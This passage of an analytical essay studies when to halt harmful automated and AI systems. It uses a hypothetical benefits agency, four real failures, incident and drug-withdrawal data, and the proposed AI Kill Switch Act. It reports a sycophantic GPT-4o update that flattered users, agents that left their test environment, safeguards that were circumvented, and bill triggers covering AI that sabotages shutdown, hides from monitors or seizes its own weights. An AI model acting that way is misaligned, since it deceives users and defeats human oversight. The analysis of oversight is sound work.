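One response is to leave K out of the decision, or at least the part of K that the developer could have avoided. That removes the reward, but it harms other people. At month 18, the formula gives a gain of 240 units if K is left out and a loss of 120 if it is included. Halting at that point would leave the agency's applicants worse off overall, although they had no say in how the supplier stored its files.

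Another response is to count K when deciding whether to halt, and then charge the developer for the part of K that the developer could have avoided. This is fairer to the applicants, but it is incomplete on its own. If the developer pays only after a halt, and a high enough K prevents the halt, the developer that has created the most dependence never pays.

The incentive has to apply while the system is running. The agency could make the contract conditional on a fallback that passes a test every few months, and pay the supplier less if the transition cost rises above an agreed level. A supplier that failed the test would lose money straight away, even if no one ordered a halt. If these tests kept K at or below 100 units, a halt would remain worthwhile until month 21.5 instead of month 16.

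The agency would have to pay for this too, because it would need to keep some caseworkers in practice on claims that the software could handle more cheaply. Their wages are part of the cost of using the system safely, so the agency should check whether it can afford them before it signs the contract, when K is still zero.

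## Checking the method against recorded cases

An analyst can make up every figure the method needs for an invented agency, but has to piece together some figures for a real case and guess the rest, because nobody kept records for this purpose. Four well-documented failures, which lasted from 45 minutes to more than four years, show how much guessing is needed.

### Four failures, from minutes to years

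Knight Capital was a US stockbroker whose automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router was ordinary software, not AI, but it is a useful extreme case because it did damage so quickly. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the US securities regulator's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied. In July 2012, a technician missed one server while updating the router's eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, old code on that server began sending the same orders repeatedly because it no longer counted the shares Knight had already traded. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares.

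The second case is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI began rolling out to ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

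Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also posts on his social network, X. On December 29, 2025, it gained a photo-editing feature, which users soon used to sexualize pictures of real women and children (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). X restricted the feature on January 14, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

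Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed money back from people on welfare. It estimated their earnings by averaging their income, which gives the wrong answer for anyone whose pay varies. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

In the table, † marks a value that is assumed or that depends on an assumption.

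| | Knight Capital | GPT-4o update | Grok image editing | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | About 9:30 a.m., August 1, 2012 | April 24, 2025† | December 29, 2025† | July 2015† |
| Recognition | About 9:30 a.m. | April 27 | January 3, 2026 at the latest | End of 2016 at the latest |
| Halt | About 10:15 a.m. | April 29 | January 14, on X only | November 2019 |
| Time to halt, D | 45 minutes | 5 days† | 16 days† | 52 months† |
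| Stock at the halt | 397 million unwanted share trades | 5 days of exposure†, number of people harmed unknown | Up to 4.4 million images† | Up to A$1.73 billion in debts |
| Average flow | 8.8 million shares a minute | Unknown | 273,000 images a day | A$33 million a month† |
| Lifetime without a halt, L | 390 minutes† | 70 days† | 365 days† | 120 months† |
| Preventable share | 88%† | 93%† | 96%† | 57%† |
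| Repair | Knight bore a loss of over $460 million | None reported | Some images removed from X | Debts cut to zero in 2020 |
| Residual flow | Price changes on shares Knight still held or owed | Decisions users had already made | Grok's separate app, images still online | Debts already issued |

The dates were the easy part. Every L is a guess, and the stock is solid only for Knight.

OpenAI gives no count of people harmed by the sycophantic update. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* mentions 500 million active users, but that is only how many people the update could have reached. The table therefore counts days of exposure. Its figure of five days is a little too high, because the rollout took two days and the new system prompt had already reduced the harm by Sunday night. If the prompt removed half the harm for the last day and a half, the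 figure falls to 4.25 days.

The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which was at least 41% of what it posted. The Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand, according to its article *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, also counted images of men and children and estimated a total of just over 3 million, or 65%. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images, classed 12,995 of them as sexualised with the help of AI, and scaled the result up to the 4.6 million images that Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

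With a sample that large, the sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. Mistakes in deciding which images count as sexualised could cause a far larger error. The two estimates also cover different periods, so daily rates are a better comparison. These are about 200,000 images for the Times and 273,000 for CCDH.

CCDH's count stops about a week before the halt. The 4.4 million in the table comes from extending its daily average to January 14, but the rate probably didn't hold that long. Peryton Intelligence, a firm that tracks online hate, found that requests peaked at 199,612 on January 2, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. That peak is lower than CCDH's average, so either one of the groups is wrong or they counted different things. For instance, one request might produce several images.

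The Robodebt figures also differ. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from the Prime Minister of Australia, refers to more than 500,000 victims. One count may include people whose debts were small, or who were cleared after months of worry, while another leaves them out.

### Doubling and halving the lifetime

Two of the four lifetimes have some basis. Knight's 390 minutes run to the end of the trading day. The 70 days for GPT-4o are based on how often OpenAI updated the model, because the next update might have removed the fault. OpenAI said it had released five major updates in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. The year for Grok and the ten years for Robodebt are only round numbers.

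The next table applies the constant-flow formula, 1 − D/L, to each case and then gives the amount of harm still to come at the halt. Every figure in it depends on an assumption.

| | L halved | L as assumed | L doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 77%, 1.3 billion shares | 88%, 3.0 billion shares | 94%, 6.5 billion shares |
| GPT-4o update | 86%, 30 days | 93%, 65 days | 96%, 135 days |
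| Grok | 91%, 45 million images | 96%, 95 million images | 98%, 195 million images |
| Robodebt | 13%, A$0.3 billion | 57%, A$2.3 billion | 78%, A$6.3 billion |

Doubling or halving L barely changes the preventable share in the first three cases, because D/L, the part a halt can't prevent, is small to begin with. But the amount of harm prevented roughly doubles or halves along with L. So an analyst can say with some confidence that these halts came early in the life of the fault, if it would have lasted roughly as long as assumed, but not how much harm they prevented. The share therefore doesn't help with a decision that depends on weighing that harm against what would be lost by stopping.

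The Robodebt result depends heavily on how long we assume the scheme would have run without the halt. If it would have run for five years, the halt came eight months before the end and prevented A$0.3 billion in debts. If it would have run for ten years, the halt prevented more than eight times as much.

L could be wrong by more than a factor of two. The SEC notes that Knight had trouble meeting its capital requirements after only 45 minutes, so its lenders or the exchanges might well have cut it off long before the market closed. If they had done so after an hour, Knight's own halt would have prevented 25% of the trades instead of 88%.

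The shape of the flow can matter more than L. Grok's undressing pictures were partly a craze, so the flow would probably have fallen even without the halt. Suppose it halved every two weeks from launch, starting from a level that gives CCDH's 3 million images in the first 11 days. The halt would then have prevented about 3.2 million images, or 45% of the total, instead of the 95 million in the table. Doubling L to two years changes neither figure, because almost nothing is left to prevent after the first few months. The 95 million isn't a sound estimate, because the formula assumes a constant flow and the craze went viral over New Year.

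At Knight, by contrast, the flow rose. While trying to find the fault and stop the harm, staff removed the new code from the seven servers on which it was working. That exposed the old code on those servers too, and they began repeating orders as the eighth was already doing. Because the flow was rising, the average of 8.8 million shares a minute understates how much the last minutes added, and so how much each further minute would have added.

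### Warnings that came long before the halt

The cases differ in which stage of the delay took the longest.

Knight had a chance to detect the fault before it did any harm. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the router and described an error in it, but the messages weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened, senior staff did notice unusual positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, and Knight had no procedure that told them when to disconnect, so they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. If they had disconnected it after ten minutes, without understanding the fault, they would have avoided the other 35 of its 45 minutes of trading, or about 78% of the shares at the average rate.

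OpenAI also had a warning before the launch, when some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI launched the update, a decision it now calls wrong. I think this warning was weaker than Knight's unread e-mails or the Robodebt warnings, because the testers' doubts were vague and mostly about tone, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed them. Once the update was out, recognition took about three days and the halt two more. The halt included about a day for the rollback itself, which OpenAI did slowly to keep the service stable.

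For Grok, recognition came by January 3 at the latest. Fatimah quotes a post from Grok's account, made that day or shortly before, that admitted lapses in safeguards and promised urgent fixes. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its company knows, but the international press was already covering the story by then. X restricted the feature 11 days after January 3, and that delay makes up 69% of the time to halt.

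Robodebt is the clearest case of a delay in deciding. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but that the government persisted with it until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* cites several inquiries by oversight bodies and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. The tribunal decisions are the strongest evidence because they addressed the scheme's legal basis, not just how it treated people.

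About 35 of the 52 months fell between the end of 2016 and the halt. At a constant rate, the government would have raised A$1.2 billion of the A$1.73 billion in that time. The actual share could be higher or lower, because the rate is only an average. Better monitoring would not have helped much, because newspapers had already reported the scheme's faults.

These four cases are famous because they went badly. Similar warnings that turned out to be wrong don't lead to royal commissions, so the record makes early warnings look more reliable than they were.

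### What the halts left behind

The slowest halt was followed by the most complete repair. In 2020 Australia's government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaged income, and the then prime minister apologised that June, according to an overview by APRA (2024), the country's financial regulator. Money is easy to return when the government has a record of whom it took it from, but that record doesn't include the years of distress. Repair also started late, because the November 2019 halt only stopped the government raising *new* debts solely from averaged income, which did nothing that day for people who already had a debt.

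Deleting an image only partly repairs the harm, since anyone may have saved a copy. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, or about 29 of 101, were still on X on January 15, the day after the restriction. That sample is too small to give a reliable removal rate for the estimated 23,000 such images in total. The restriction was also incomplete, because Grok's separate app could reportedly still undress people in photographs.

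In Knight's case, the stock was the unwanted positions the firm had built up. When the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion too much in the shares of 80 companies and sold $3.15 billion too much in the shares of 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions, and some of that loss depended on how prices moved before it could close them. This was committed harm in the sense used earlier. The trades had also moved market prices, so some other investors got a worse deal than they would have otherwise and some got a better one. The SEC (2013) later settled its charges against Knight for $12 million, but the settlement did not reverse those trades.

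OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update lists many changes to its testing but no remedy for users who had acted on bad advice. It's hard to see what the remedy would be, since OpenAI would first have to identify those users.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Four cases are too few to show how common halts are. Perez tried to find out from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms in which an AI system played a necessary part. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and applied the rules to the other 1,400. He excluded 187 of these because he found the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

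Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded every incident from the reports without seeing the other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything did, and whether stopping it would have been feasible.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by companies or other private organisations, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases. A technical cutoff built into the system, which most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", accounted for only 32, or 13% of the stops.

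Perez then asked what had been missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. He found that a stop was possible in principle in all of them. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, something necessary for a stop was missing, and in 506 of these it was legal or institutional authority rather than technology. But technology was missing in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm and in 30 of 35 cases involving systems that act with little supervision.

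These numbers are more reliable for some questions than for others. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Since most incidents had no stop, two coders who often answered "no stop" would agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, which is modest. Perez also checked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five, so two models can agree and both be wrong.

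The 80% figure still holds up reasonably well. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, it is 82.6%. Where the models disagreed and no other rule settled it, Perez counted a stop. Resolving the disputed cases the other way raises the figure to about 86%.

The figure of 506 is much less certain. One coding rule automatically assigned harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, to the legal column because it treated the problem as the lack of a duty to take the material down. Someone who thinks the real problem is that no technology can reliably screen such content would move many of these cases to the other column. Perez calculates that moving only the cases where this rule settled a disagreement would lower the legal share from 80% to 68%. The models had applied the same rule themselves in hundreds of other cases.

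The database is biased toward systems that kept running, because newspapers may never report a case in which an operator noticed a fault and stopped the system before anyone was badly hurt. So we can't conclude that 80% of all harmful AI systems keep running unchecked.

### One event, two kinds of victim

Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the system has already done its harm. His example is a security robot that ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and then carried on with its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study records no stop because nobody interrupted the harm while it was happening.

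The collision with the child lasted only a moment, so there was no time to halt the robot between the start of the harm and its end. L and the preventable harm are therefore both close to zero for that child. Withdrawing the robots completely protected the next child who would have walked past one, because the harm to that child hadn't begun.

The benefits agency case also has both kinds of victim, so whether the halt worked depends on whether we mean the people the agency had already refused or those who applied later.

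Perez doesn't apply the rule consistently. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber suspended the tests. Perez counts this as a stop, although the harm was already complete, as it was in the child's collision. He also counts Robodebt as stopped by a court, though he notes that the government had already abandoned the method when the court set aside a debt. I think the Uber coding is more useful, since suspending the tests could save other pedestrians. Applying it throughout would turn some of the 972 incidents into stops, but we can't tell how many without going back through them.

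The 20% of incidents with a stop can't be put straight into the timing formulas. If D and L were independent and exponential, and the halt came first in 20% of cases, halts would take four times as long, on average, as the harmful operation lasts, and they would prevent 20% of the expected harm. But a collision is over almost at once, while a scheme like Robodebt lasts for years, and the database counts each as one incident. Perez's categories show what stopped a system, but not how long it had been running or how much harm was still to come.

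### What 462 withdrawn medicines can add

The record on timing is much longer outside AI. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) identified medicines that regulators or manufacturers had taken off the market somewhere in the world, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. For each medicine, they looked for the years when it was launched, when someone first reported the harmful reaction, and when it was first withdrawn.

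| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

(The first two rows don't add up to the third because each is a separate median.)

The middle row roughly covers the stages after recognition: working out whether the medicine caused the reaction, deciding whether to withdraw it, and getting it off the shelves. For the middle half of the medicines, this took between 1 and 15 years. Side effects were reported sooner for newer medicines, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that a quicker first report was not associated with a quicker withdrawal afterwards.

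That fits Robodebt, where almost three years passed between widespread criticism and the halt. The reasons may be similar. Onakpoya and colleagues suspect that regulators struggle to establish cause and act inconsistently once they have a report. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, accounts of individual patients that make it hard to separate a drug's effects from those of the illness it was treating. It is often easier to trace a wrong refusal to a screening system, since the agency can run the same application again, but tracing a suicide to a chatbot may be as hard as tracing a patient's harm to a drug.

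From 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole list. Part of this apparent improvement, and of the shorter intervals for newer medicines, could arise because the list leaves out slow withdrawals of recent medicines. A medicine launched in 2005 could get onto the list only if somebody withdrew it within about nine years.

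The list has a second gap, nearly the opposite of the one in Perez's data, because it includes only medicines that were withdrawn. It leaves out harmful medicines still on sale and safe ones that survived a false alarm. Onakpoya and colleagues also don't know how many patients each medicine harmed or how long the first reaction went unreported. The review therefore gives part of D, for successful halts only, but not the data needed to calculate the stock, the flow or L.

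The three-year figure also can't be used as a forecast for AI. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it in hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas supplies of a medicine are spread across pharmacies and homes. Medicines also stay on the market for decades, while the retired AI models listed earlier lasted between 2 and 29 months. A process that took three years from the first report would have come too late for all of them, though it might still have been in time for a long-running public scheme or a fault that passed from each model to its successor.

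Medicines withdrawn in one country often stayed on sale in others, and this finding does carry over easily to AI because it has little to do with chemistry. Of the 462 medicines, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Withdrawals were rarest in Africa, where many regulators have the least capacity to monitor medicines. An AI system halted by one government or on one platform can also keep running elsewhere, as Grok's separate app reportedly did.

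## Deciding whether to halt when the evidence is uncertain

So far the benefits agency has known that its screening system was at fault, but in practice it has to act while it only suspects a fault. In month 8 someone connects the complaints from the five district offices, and staff need another two months to trace the cause. The agency can pause the system for those two months or leave it running.

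### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct. If it is, a pause prevents 100 wrong refusals a month, so the expected number prevented is p × f. The pause also costs users the monthly benefit b, whether or not there is a fault. Leaving transition cost aside, a pause pays when:

p × f > b

With f at 100 and b at 60, p has to exceed 0.6 to justify halting. A fallback that halves b lowers that threshold to 0.3. A manager who insists on being 95% sure would leave the system running at p = 0.9. Without a fallback, leaving it running would be expected to do 2 × (90 − 60) = 60 units more harm than halting it over the two months, where a unit is as bad as one wrong refusal.

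Transition cost matters mainly when the suspicion is wrong. If it is correct, the agency will have to stop the system in two months anyway, so a pause only brings the changeover forward. That even saves 40 units, because the transition cost grows by 20 a month. If the suspicion is wrong, the agency has paid for a changeover it didn't need, which costs 160 units at month 8, and users have lost 120 units of benefit. In general:

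break-even p = loss if wrong / (gain if correct + loss if wrong)

The last row of the table shows a partial halt, in which caseworkers decide every refusal and the system keeps approving claims. Its figures are based on the assumptions that caseworkers catch 80 of the 100 errors, that the extra checks cost 5 units a month, and that setting them up costs 10 units.

| Response during the two months | Gain if the suspicion is correct | Loss if it is wrong | Break-even p |
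|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause, no transition cost | 80 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Full pause with a fallback, no transition cost | 140 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Full pause | 120 | 280 | 0.70 |
| Full pause with a fallback that also halves transition cost | 160 | 140 | 0.47 |
| Caseworkers decide every refusal | 150 | 20 | 0.12 |

The 160 units are probably too high for a pause, since the agency wouldn't hire permanent staff for two months' work. But the partial halt would still be the better choice for most values of p. At p = 0.5 it is worth 65 units on average, compared with 10 for a full pause with the fallback. The full pause is better only when p is above about 0.92.

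### Late detection and false alarms

If an agency waits for more evidence, a real fault can do more harm, but if it halts the system after every bad week, it will keep stopping a sound one. A simple method for managing this trade-off is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small signs of trouble and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

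Suppose the agency normally gets two serious complaints a week about refusals, and a fault would raise that to four. Spread over five offices, four complaints a week are easy to miss. CUSUM pools them and keeps a score, C. Each week the agency adds the number of complaints and subtracts 3, the midpoint between two and four. If the score falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

C(this week) = the larger of 0 and C(last week) + complaints − 3

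In a normal week the score tends to fall, and with a fault it tends to rise. In this run, complaints from a fault start to arrive in week 5:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Score C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The alarm comes in week 7 with a threshold of 3 and in week 10 with a threshold of 6. One week's complaint count is weak evidence, since week 2, when nothing was wrong, had as many complaints as weeks 5 and 10.

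If complaints arrive at random and independently of one another, the average performance of each threshold follows from the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such counts:

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay once complaints rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| 6 | About 8 years | 6.2 weeks |

Either threshold would find the fault much faster than the agency did, where nobody connected the complaints for five months. The higher threshold takes about three weeks longer than the lower one, which means about 67 more wrong refusals, but it avoids about 2.5 false alarms over two years. If every alarm led to a full pause without a fallback, those false alarms would cause about 700 units of harm, so the higher threshold is clearly better. If an alarm only sent refusals to caseworkers, the false alarms would cause about 50 units, and the choice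 would be close. The agency could also use both thresholds, with someone reading the complaints when the score reaches 3 and caseworkers taking over refusals when it reaches 6.

The value of p depends on how common faults are as well as on the alarm. Suppose the supplier had updated the system three months before week 5, so the agency already expected any new complaints to start about then. The 24 complaints in weeks 5 to 10 are about 103 times as likely if the average rate is four a week as if it is two. If one update in 100 introduces a fault like this, the odds of a fault are 103 to 99, and p is about 0.51. If one in 20 does, p is about 0.84. At 0.51, the agency should send refusals to caseworkers, but it shouldn't order a full pause without a fallback.

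These figures are optimistic, because real complaints are not independent. A newspaper story about the agency could double complaints in a week even if nothing was wrong, and applicants who can't read the refusal letter may never complain. The method will also fail if nobody is required to act on the alarm, which could then be ignored just as Knight Capital's e-mails went unread.

### When a choice cannot be undone

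The break-even of 0.6 assumes that the agency can reverse its decision after the investigation, either by restarting a paused system or by stopping a running one. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions in which only one option can be undone, such as whether to build on wild land. They found that when better information is expected, the reversible option is worth more than a calculation based on current knowledge suggests. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value *quasi-option value*.

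Suppose p is 0.5 at month 8, with 16 months left to run, no fallback and no transition cost. Each month, a permanent halt would prevent an expected 50 wrong refusals but lose 60 units of benefit, so over 16 months it would be 160 units worse than running the system. Suppose instead that the agency pauses the system for two months and then decides. If it finds a fault, it keeps the system off and gains 16 × 40 = 640 units. If it finds none, it restarts the system and has lost 120 units. The expected gain is 260 units, which is 420 units better than the permanent halt at the same p. That difference is the quasi-option value of being able to restart.

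Leaving the system running has a similar advantage if the agency can still stop it at month 10. This choice then gains 14 × 40 = 560 units if there is a fault and loses nothing if there isn't, for an average of 280. The table compares each choice with running the system to month 24 whatever the investigation finds.

| What the agency can undo at month 10 | Value of stopping now, at p = 0.5 | Value of continuing now, at p = 0.5 | Stopping now is better if p exceeds |
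|---|---|---|---|
| Either choice | 260 | 280 | 0.60 |
| Only stopping | 260 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Only continuing | −160 | 280 | 0.92 |

The second row applies when no halt could prevent the remaining harm after two more months of operation. This could happen if the agency were about to give other offices copies that it couldn't recall, or if a developer were about to release a model's weights. A one-in-six chance of a fault would then justify a pause.

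Permanent damage also favours a pause when a later halt would still work. The 0.6 is based on the full damage from every wrong refusal made during the investigation, all of which the agency has to count if the damage is permanent. If the agency could later undo half the damage from each refusal, f would be only 50. That is less than b, so a full pause wouldn't be worthwhile even if the agency were certain of the fault.

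The third row applies when the halt itself is permanent, for example because the supplier would delete the model or dismiss the only team that can run it. The agency should then keep the system running unless it is almost certain of the fault. It could do better by paying the supplier to keep a copy, which would make the halt reversible and return the break-even to 0.6.

The pause has quasi-option value only if the agency learns something during it. If nobody investigates, the agency will know no more at month 10 than at month 8.

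### What the AI Kill Switch Act would let a government stop

A law that lets a government order a halt also sets conditions for the order, and these limit how much harm the halt can prevent. Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, with Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their models, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down entirely. The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to use these capabilities. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would have no direct control over the shutdown, according to Anadolu Agency.

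The bill covers an AI system only if it took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The agency's screening software would be far too small to qualify, as would most of the systems that governments use to decide on benefits.

Before it can issue an emergency order, the department has to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A government that relies on this trigger can't prevent the first $100 million:

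largest preventable share = 1 − $100 million / total damage without a halt

An order that comes after $100 million in damage can prevent at most 75% of the damage from a fault that would do $400 million in total, and at most 33% if the total would be $150 million. If the total would be below $100 million, the order comes too late to prevent any of it. The case for acting on a suspicion is strongest for the first ten deaths, because they can't be reversed.

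The reporting rule could add to the delay, because companies have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Suppose a fault does $10 million of damage a day for 40 days. The damage reaches the threshold on day 10. If the company recognises this at once but takes the full 15 days to report it, the department may not hear until day 25, when the damage is $250 million. A halt can then prevent at most 37.5% of the total damage, down from 75% on day 10. The department might learn of the incident sooner from the news, and the company can halt its own system at any time.

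Other triggers need no damage at all. They include:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission

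An order based on one of these triggers could come before the first harm, in time to prevent even a sudden catastrophe. But somebody has to notice the behaviour first, and concealment is hard to notice. The last trigger is also so broad that, read literally, it might cover a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users.

The bill does not guarantee the graduated response that its sponsors describe. An order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill only requires the department to consider a framework for responding to a "credible risk" before an incident. Under that framework, companies would slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities, or move users to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether such steps could disrupt critical infrastructure. If it left backups out of its rules, companies could comply without having a fallback for users.

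The bill partly protects quasi-option value by requiring a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so that investigators can study the system and somebody can restart it. But the bill sets no end date for an order. An order that lapsed after a few weeks unless the department renewed it with new evidence would better suit a decision made under uncertainty.

### The arguments over the bill

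The sponsors of the bill announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argue mainly that no law currently guarantees that the most powerful systems can be stopped. They also object that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and they want a clear authority and process instead. In an AI Policy Institute poll cited in the release, 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. One supporter of the bill, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, adds that companies able to stop their AI agents can release products faster and sell them in riskier markets.

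The June order supports the argument about authority. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports Alan Rozenshtein's argument in *Lawfare* that the order showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. If governments are going to order halts anyway, a law that sets out the grounds for a halt and a right of appeal is better than improvising with export controls.

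It is less clear that the bill would have helped in the two incidents its sponsors cite, the June withdrawal and the break-in at Hugging Face. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) adds that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI hadn't released one of the models involved.

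The June case fits no better. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That is evidence of a risk, but nothing in the public record suggests that a covered incident had occurred. The department would probably have had no grounds for an order under the new law, though the Commerce Department could still have used the old law.

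The bill also leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. Rep. Ted Lieu called these models a difficult problem in comments republished by his office. No order could recall the downloaded copies, so a company's decision whether to release the weights is the last point at which a halt would reach the whole system.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the bill in the Reason article *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks a government kill switch over any communications technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if officials abused it, and that it conflicts with free speech. He also cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of similar fears.

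The risk of misuse is the most serious objection, because most of the bill's safeguards apply only after the halt. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force during the review. The department then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request is denied. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the department's deadline, and longer if the company has to go to court. Suspending every order during an appeal would be worse, since a company could keep a dangerous system running just by appealing. Requiring the department to publish its evidence within days would be a more useful check. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline.

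Thierer also doubts that the government could act in time. The June order is some evidence against him, since Fable 5 went offline within hours of the written order. But officials took most of a day to get that far, and the harm at Knight Capital was over in 45 minutes. For faults that fast, the useful part of the bill is the requirement that companies be able to stop their own systems. Thierer worries that companies would meet this requirement and do nothing more, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". That could happen, but a minimum standard still helps if some companies would otherwise fall below it.

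Other critics think the proposals leave too much unsettled. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls it dangerously unclear who would order a halt, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, list more practical questions that officials have to answer: where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. H.R. 9917 addresses the last question through audits and inspections. It is weaker on control, because its orders go to the AI company, while another firm may own the chips or the network connection that needs to be cut.

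These details matter to users too. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if officials use it too aggressively or without clear standards. In the terms used here, he is worried about orders issued when p × f is less than b.

In late October, the bill had 12 cosponsors (ten Democrats and two Republicans) and no recorded votes, according to PRIA's legislative tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*. Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of November 26, 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers then, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

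A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow suspension orders before any damage occurs. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This could include an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face attack. It would also allow more false alarms, as a lower CUSUM threshold does. The number would depend on what probability of catastrophe counts as a "risk", which the quoted wording doesn't specify.

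## Comparing a stop capability with earlier detection, slower release and easier repair

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems. An organisation that uses such a system could also spend money on finding faults sooner, releasing the system more slowly, or preparing to repair any damage.

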